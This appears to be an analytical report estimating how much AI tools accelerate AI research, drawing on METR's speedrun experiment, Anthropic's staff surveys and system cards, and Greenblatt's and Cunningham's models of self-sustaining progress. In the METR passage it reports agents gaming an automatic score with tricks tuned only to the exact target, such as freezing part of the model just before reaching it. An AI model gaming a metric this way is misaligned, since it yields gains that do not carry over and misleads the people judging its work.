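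METR (2026) estimated how much work this took. Two leading contestants described their work on six records, which took about 24 hours each and together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six records the contestants had described. Since early 2025, each further 1% of speed has taken roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

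The first 18 or so records were far cheaper, at around $200 for each 1%. An earlier analysis by METR (2026) sorted the records by whether contestants had copied an idea from elsewhere, adapted one or invented one. Most early records copied or adapted known techniques, so other people had already done much of the work. Later contestants had to invent more, and METR estimates that an original change took about 8 times as much effort per 1% as a copied one.

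The rise in cost clearly shows diminishing returns, but METR was surprised that the cost then stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Contestants said that good ideas were getting scarcer but that they were also getting better at finding them. Both had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

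METR then gave six AI models the code from record 78, whose training run took about 86 seconds, and a budget of up to $10,000 each to cover running the model and its experiments. METR reran the results many times to remove lucky measurements and found that two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had made no progress. GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

METR summarises this as an *expenditure horizon*, the amount of spending at which a person would have achieved the same improvement as the agent. The agent is the better buy only below that amount. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. With $10,000, people would have gained about 4% at their usual rate. The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

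An agent that is good value for the first $3,000 is worse value when it is run again. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the low branches, few apples are left for a second run, however large its budget. A better model can reach higher, so each new model may bring a new but limited gain.

In this contest, the gain would add little to the overall pace. Contestants cut training time by 57% in roughly 15 months, and at that rate the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 found equals about eight days of progress. If a new model arrived every six months and each found another 1.5%, agents working alone would speed up the contest by about 4%.

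Some of the agents' improvements were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% from GPT-5.5. He rejected tricks that worked only for the exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached that target. He praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but described most of the changes as fiddling with settings and thought they would be less useful for other models. An automatic score therefore makes agents productive but also rewards gains that won't carry over.

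METR's test may understate what AI can contribute. Record 78 already included some improvements by AI, so fewer easy ones were left. The agents also used their chips inefficiently, and METR didn't measure how well people do with AI help, which is how most researchers use it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the tests leave out newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends. But some of the models may have trained on this contest, which would make them look better than they are on new problems.

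### When AI improves only one part

Even if agents kept finding improvements to one kind of code, overall progress could stall. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a model in which training needs two processes and each uses some of the compute. For example, a company may run a model to produce practice answers and then update the model based on how good they were. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and $A$ is the efficiency of the whole, the compute costs add up:

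$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 2, so that each takes half the compute and $A = 1$. If AI makes the second process 10 times as efficient, $1/A$ falls to $0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55$, and the whole becomes 1.82 times as efficient. By Amdahl's law, applied here to compute instead of time, the whole can never become more than twice as efficient unless the first process improves too.

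Now suppose that, without AI, people would make both processes 30% more efficient every year. With AI, the second process doubles in efficiency each year. The table shows how much the whole improves both if people stop working on the first process and if they keep improving it by 30% a year.

| Year | Overall gain, first process fixed | Overall gain, first process improves by 30% | Algorithmic progress compared with no AI |
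|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 58% | 1.7× |
| 2 | 20% | 51% | 1.6× |
| 3 | 11% | 45% | 1.4× |
| 4 | 6% | 41% | 1.3× |
| 5 | 3% | 37% | 1.2× |

The last column applies when people keep improving the first process. AI helps just as much with the second process in year 5 as in year 1, but the speedup fades because that process takes up less and less of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speedup a "growth spurt". Anyone who assumed the first-year speedup would last would be too optimistic. A new spurt could begin if AI learned to improve the first process as well.

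They expect larger gains where checking an improvement takes little time and compute. If agents make a trained model run faster, they can measure the speedup within minutes. But a new architecture may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it is better. If so, agents would first make models run faster, and architecture research would become the bottleneck.

The formula doesn't fit every pair of improvements. If a new architecture needs half as many calculations and better code makes each calculation twice as fast, training becomes four times as fast. These gains multiply, so slow progress on the architecture wouldn't make faster code any less valuable. Work on the code would stop helping only when the code couldn't be made any faster.

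### What remains slow

AI shortens delays most when a quick check shows whether the agent has succeeded. Repairing broken experiments is the clearest example, and finding ordinary bugs partly qualifies. Review is still needed, but it shifts from finding faults in the code to judging which faults matter and whether the conclusion follows from the results. Compute remains scarce even if AI makes some software much faster, because the software that uses the most chips probably has the least room to improve.

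People also still choose research directions, although this could change quickly if AI judgement keeps improving. The wait for the largest training runs may remain a bottleneck for longer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that these runs can take three months or more. A company could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same capability in a shorter run. But it is unclear how far either approach can go.

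The hypothetical 100-day project from the section on Amdahl's law shows roughly how much each kind of relief could help. With AI, the project took 58 days: 8 for coding, 10 for analysis and writing, 20 for planning and meetings, and 20 waiting for runs. If agents cut the coding and waiting by a further quarter, the project would take 51 days, and the multiplier would rise from 1.72 to 1.96. If they also chose experiments well enough that the team needed a quarter fewer of them, the coding, waiting and analysis would all shrink by another quarter. The project would then take about 43 days, and the multiplier would be 2.3.

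## How much does faster coding speed up algorithmic progress at the leading laboratories?

Outsiders can't time a leading laboratory with and without AI, so they have to work from what the companies report. Anthropic has published the most. In 2026 it gave three figures, each about half the one before:

- Its engineers merge 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.
- Its research staff think they produce about 4 times as much as they would without AI.
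- Its overall progress is less than 2 times as fast.

Kwa's formula turned the eightfold rise in code into a labour gain of about 2.5, so the survey figure of 4 looks high. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation that reduces 4 to less than 2, so that step is harder to check.

### What the staff reported

The fourfold figure is the median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) gives a geometric mean of about 4 for technical staff and describes the answers as widely spread. A geometric mean multiplies answers instead of adding them, so 2 and 8 average to 4 instead of 5, and a few very large answers have less influence.

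Anthropic finds the figure plausible but thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The gains that staff report have risen quickly. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, its staff reported a gain of 50%. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that in February 2026 they put the gain from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at a median of 2 times and a mean of 2.5 times. Outside Anthropic the rise looks slower. The technical workers in METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about past overestimates.

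Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that the serial labour acceleration is anywhere near 4x. This is how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. He guesses, with low confidence, that it is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for engineering alone. He thinks Anthropic employees who have studied the question would put the acceleration closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

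Todd is sceptical for similar reasons, and adds that the survey was informal and over-represented the heaviest AI users. He also offers a rough check based on METR's tests. Opus 4.6 completes about half of the tasks that take a person 14 hours, and 80% of those that take an hour. These tasks are tidier than most research, so he guesses that the model could automate less than half of a researcher's work. By Amdahl's law, this would make her less than twice as fast, unless she switched to projects that need a lot of basic engineering. However, the check applies to Opus 4.6, which is weaker than Mythos Preview.

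A smaller survey in the Mythos Preview card also suggests the model was far from replacing its users. Only one of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects a follow-up conversation would have lowered both numbers.

### Anthropic's case for less than 2×

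In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also had to explain why its models had recently improved faster, since its danger threshold is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking this had not happened.

It credited human research for the gains it could identify. It also argued that a jump at Mythos Preview would reflect help from older models, and so would be little evidence of what Mythos Preview itself could do. Greenblatt thinks the opposite follows, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more.

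In the first weeks of use, some Anthropic staff said the model had made major research contributions on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

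A productivity gain speeds up progress less than proportionally, because experiments also need compute. Anthropic combined a fourfold productivity gain with its best estimates of how progress responds to researchers' output, and estimated that progress would be less than twice as fast. It added that doubling the pace of progress would need "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or a productivity gain of around 40 times.

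The claim about 40 is much more informative than the claim about 2. Multipliers of 1.2 and 1.9 are both below 2, but research could reach the threshold much sooner if the multiplier is 1.9 than if it is 1.2.

### Greenblatt's conversion

Greenblatt does the same conversion in public. He starts with the production function from the section on compute, with σ at 1 and the serial labour acceleration as $L$. Algorithmic progress then goes

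$$L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

times as fast. The tools leave experiment compute, $E$, at 1. He then assumes that better algorithms account for about two thirds of overall AI progress and larger training runs for the other third, which AI doesn't speed up. Overall progress therefore goes

$$M = \tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

times as fast. With fourfold labour, algorithmic progress goes 2.14 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times. Doubling overall progress means making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, because $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$. That takes a labour gain of $2.5^{1/0.55} = 5.3$. Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55 gives 1.27 for algorithmic progress and 1.18 overall.

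He considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the exponent matters for several labour gains, including Kwa's 2.5 and the fortyfold gain that Anthropic says a doubling would need.

| Labour gain | Algorithmic progress, exponent 0.55 | Overall, exponent 0.3 | Overall, exponent 0.55 | Overall, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
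| 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 40 | 7.61 | 2.35 | 5.40 | 9.15 |

If the labour gain is 1.55, overall progress is 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast, and the exponent makes little difference. If the gain is 4, whether Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold depends on the exponent. For now, a better measurement of the labour gain would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than a better estimate of the exponent.

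Greenblatt says that if he came to believe in a fourfold serial acceleration, his median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding would fall from 4 years to about 1.3. Almost all of that change would come from concluding that current models are more capable than he had thought, rather than from the faster progress itself.

### Why might a doubling need a fortyfold gain?

In the table, a 40-fold labour gain more than doubles overall progress even at the lowest exponent. If Anthropic's survey measures serial labour acceleration and Greenblatt is right about the other constants, the company's claim implies an exponent of only $\ln 2.5/\ln 40 = 0.25$. With that exponent, the fourfold gain would make overall progress 1.27 times as fast.

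You can also get Anthropic's answer without a low exponent, if extra labour helps a good deal at first and much less later, as it does when σ is below 1. With a weight of 0.55 on labour and σ at about 0.56, fourfold labour makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and doubling it takes fortyfold labour. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30 times, so this version doesn't contradict him by much.

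Diminishing returns could have the same effect. Greenblatt's formula describes the pace of progress when the tools first arrive, before researchers have used up the easier discoveries. Anthropic's threshold concerns a whole year of progress, and the company says it expects returns to research effort to diminish over time.

Suppose a team's rate of improvement halves each time algorithms become twice as efficient, and that growth in staff and chips normally offsets this, so that efficiency triples every year. In an ordinary year, efficiency rises from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. If AI makes research $x$ times as productive all year, the gain is $2x$ and efficiency ends the year at $1 + 2x$.

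Fourfold labour gives $x = 2.14$, so efficiency ends the year at 5.3. That is $\ln 5.3/\ln 3 = 1.5$ ordinary years of algorithmic progress, which makes overall progress 1.34 times as fast as usual, instead of 1.76 times. To double the pace of overall progress, the team would need 2.5 ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one year, or an efficiency of $3^{2.5} = 15.6$. That requires $x = 7.3$, and therefore a labour gain of $7.3^{1/0.55} \approx 37$.

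So if discoveries get harder this fast, Greenblatt's constants can produce almost exactly the figure he finds hard to believe. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the rate of improvement fell by 29% instead of 50% at each doubling of efficiency, a labour gain of about 13 would be enough.

The survey answers from Anthropic's staff may also not correspond to any precise kind of productivity, and Greenblatt accepts that Anthropic could be right if so. The two positions agree if an answer of 4 means a serial acceleration of about 1.55, and an answer of 40 would mean about 5.

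Anthropic hasn't said which of these explanations for its claim, if any, is correct. Greenblatt suspects that the company has its own forecasting model, less alarming than the public ones, and uses it to make decisions. He wants the company to publish it or let outsiders review it privately.

### How much of progress is algorithmic?

Greenblatt's figure of two thirds for algorithms' share of progress is also an estimate, and other evidence suggests a smaller share. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year, while the compute used to train models grows by a factor of 4 to 5. If a tenfold rise in either adds equally to progress, algorithms account for $\ln 3/(\ln 3 + \ln 4.5) = 42\%$ of it. With that share, fourfold labour makes overall progress 1.48 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress takes about 9 times as much labour.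 If algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, the highest estimate they cite, the share is 60% and the result is close to Greenblatt's.

Ho and colleagues' study of language models up to 2023 is consistent with a share as low as 5%. At that share, even quadrupling labour would speed up overall progress by only 6%. But the study left out the later phases of training, which have become more important.

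The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a more detailed model. In it, labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The resulting algorithmic improvements combine with larger training runs to give overall progress. Greenblatt calls his own formula a simplified version of this model with somewhat different constants. He understands that in the full model, doubling overall progress takes a labour gain of about 8.

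Greenblatt's figure of 5.3 would become 8 if the exponent in his formula were 0.44 instead of 0.55, or if the algorithmic share were 47% instead of 67%. Both values are well within the range of published estimates, so the gap between 5.3 and 8 is a small disagreement. The extra input matters more for future tools, because an AI that helped researchers choose better experiments would speed up progress without any gain in labour or compute, and Greenblatt's formula can't represent that directly.

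Todd estimates that a labour gain of 1.6 makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives the same result, but this is weak confirmation because Todd cites Greenblatt for the labour gain. Todd also says the AI Futures team told him their estimate was similar. In the default version of their model, a company at this point would still be about two years from the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly.

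### Did AI cause the jump at Mythos Preview?

These conversions can be checked against the models' measured progress. According to Todd, Anthropic's capability index shows that Mythos Preview represented about six months of ordinary progress in two months. If AI help alone explained this, it would have had to triple the pace of progress, which by Greenblatt's formula would require a labour gain of about 12. Anthropic's staff credited Opus 4.6, the best model available shortly beforehand, with a gain of 2 to 2.5, which converts to progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

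Todd considers three other explanations:

- The jump may be a fluke, or Anthropic may have caught up after falling behind.
- The company may have used far more training compute than usual. Mythos Preview costs about 5 times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about 5 times as large. The company couldn't repeat an increase of that size every few months.
- The model may have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help with long tasks of every kind.

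He finds a fluke or an unusually large training run most plausible. There is also some doubt about whether a jump happened. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted Anthropic's scores to the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure that combines 37 benchmarks. On that scale, Mythos Preview looks roughly on trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long tasks done by agents. If so, both charts could be right, and progress may have sped up mainly in the skills that matter most for AI research.

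Anthropic's later system cards have moved away from the conversion. In May 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't advance beyond Mythos Preview. In June, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 did, but said capabilities were still improving at a roughly constant rate. It also said its unpublished internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI.

In July, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 described a meaningful acceleration, large on some well-defined tasks but still short of a sustained doubling overall. Anthropic found that the acceleration was mostly in engineering execution and less in research judgement. The card's discussion of AI research doesn't repeat the fourfold survey result or the claim about a tenfold larger gain.

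A constant rate of improvement is only limited evidence against a speedup from AI, because a steady speedup would also produce one. If AI made progress 1.5 times as fast from early 2026 onward, the index would rise along a steeper straight line, with no further acceleration after the initial change. The later cards therefore support a multiplier below 2, but they don't distinguish 1.2 from 1.75.

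### Is the speedup feeding on itself?

A modest multiplier could still grow if each model helped researchers build a better one. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would lead to a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster without any more people or chips. Their answer depends on three links in a loop:

1. A more capable model raises research effort, which combines human labour, AI labour and experiment compute.
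2. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient.
3. More efficient algorithms make the next model more capable.

Capability here is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

For the second link, they compare growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they estimate that research effort has too. They infer that the return to research is $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$, meaning that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient.

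The third link uses the relation between models' scores and training compute. Multiplying compute by $e$ (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. The estimate assumes that more efficient algorithms help as much as more compute.

The loop sustains itself if one extra point of capability leads to enough research to produce at least one more. If each point raises research effort by a share $r$, the condition is

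$$1 \times r \times 6.5 > 1$$

so $r$ has to be more than $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies hadn't clearly shown by then that AI made engineers any faster, so the estimate starts from no gain. If productivity then rose fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, it rose by $\ln 4/16 = 9\%$ per point. Meeting the condition over those 16 points would have required productivity to rise about 12-fold.

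They call the fourfold gain "very likely to be an overestimate". Their 9% is also high because they count a gain in labour as an equal gain in research effort, although effort depends on compute too. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort 2.14-fold, or about 5% per point. If his 1.55-fold labour gain replaces the fourfold one, the figure falls to 1.5% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on growth rates that nobody has measured well.

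| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Extra effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 15% |
| 3.5× | 3× | 13% |
| 10× | 3× | 7% |
| 3× | 5× | 23% |

The third row uses the highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite. On that estimate, the reported 9% would already be above the threshold, but the adjusted 5% would not. The last row assumes faster growth in research effort, which may be closer to the present situation because spending on AI agents has grown quickly. The paper cites OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

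The paper's conclusion that progress isn't yet feeding on itself therefore looks reasonable, but mainly because the labour gain is probably well below 4. The paper stresses that it has almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable AI model adds to research effort, and that the model behind its calculation may be wrong. It also notes that better algorithms may raise capability less than the calculation assumes unless compute grows too, because some methods work well only in large models.

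They expect the return per point to rise as models improve, and Anthropic's surveys are weak evidence that it has. The reported productivity multiplier rose from about 2 with Opus 4.6 to about 4 with Mythos Preview. If six months of ordinary progress adds about 6 points, the average pace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, each point added about $\ln 2/6 = 12\%$ to reported productivity. That is above the 9% average and not far below the threshold. This estimate is very rough because it compares a median with a geometric mean and takes scores from two different indexes.

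### Readings that point higher

Anthropic's public essay *When AI builds itself* is more optimistic than the company's system cards. It argues that the evidence implies a compounding acceleration even if Claude never develops good research taste, because each researcher can direct far more work than before. Anthropic also says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.

Taken literally, Anthropic's claim is a parallel labour acceleration of 10. Converting that to a serial acceleration requires the parallelisation penalty λ from an earlier section. At λ = 0.4, having ten times as many workers is equivalent to having the original workers go 2.5 times as fast, and by Greenblatt's formula overall progress goes 1.44 times as fast. At λ = 0.7, it is equivalent to having them go 5 times as fast, and progress goes 1.95 times as fast. Even the higher result is just short of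 a doubling, and Anthropic made the claim about companies in general, not about its own research.

Companies also report what share of the work AI does, but as the first section explained, this share is not a speedup. Suppose AI takes over tasks that made up 30% of a researcher's time, and checking the results takes her two thirds as long as doing the tasks herself. AI now does 30% of the work, but her work goes only $1/(0.7 + 0.2) = 1.11$ times as fast. If she didn't have to check the results, AI's share would still be 30%, but the speedup would be 1.43. A company that rates AI as leading a certain share of its research is reporting the same kind of number. To convert it to a speedup, we need to know how much time the tasks used to take and how much human time they still need.

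A share of *spending* is more useful, because it reflects what a company is willing to pay. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its budget efficiently, the extra research effort from one more point of capability is

$$r = \gamma\, S_K$$

where $S_K$ is the share of research spending that goes on running agents, and γ (gamma) measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. They cite estimates that put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on agents. At a share of 10%, each point would add only 1.5% to 3%.

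No company has published the share of its research compute that coding agents use, though OpenAI's 100-fold growth implies that its share was at most 1% at the start of 2026. The estimates of γ are also old, and combine two studies that used different tasks and models. Still, the result agrees in direction with the survey-based estimate, and it doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity.

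Forecasts are another source of high estimates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of its essay, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Participants in a METR study in August 2025 were more cautious. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Both forecasts are about future models, so someone could accept Clark's and still believe that AI speeds up research by only 1.2 times today.

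### Where the estimates part ways

Most of the disagreement about the present speedup comes from different estimates of the labour gain. The exponent and the algorithmic share matter more when estimating how large a labour gain would be needed for a doubling. The table uses Greenblatt's constants unless it gives another value.

| Comparison | Results | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's survey and Greenblatt's own estimate | 1.76× and 1.18× overall | Labour gain: 4 or 1.55 |
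| Anthropic's survey and Kwa's estimate from lines of code | 1.76× and 1.44× overall | Labour gain: 4 or 2.5 |
| Todd and Greenblatt | 1.2× and 1.18× overall | Almost none |
| Greenblatt's highest and lowest exponents, with fourfold labour | 2.09× and 1.34× overall | Exponent: 0.7 or 0.3 |
| Greenblatt's share and the growth rates in Cunningham and colleagues, with fourfold labour | 1.76× and 1.48× overall | Algorithmic share: 67% or 42% |
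| Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project | Doubling needs 5.3× or 8× labour | Exponent (0.55 or 0.44) or algorithmic share (67% or 47%) |
| Greenblatt and Anthropic | Doubling needs 5.3× or about 40× labour | Exponent (0.55 or 0.25), a lower σ, diminishing returns, or what the survey measures |
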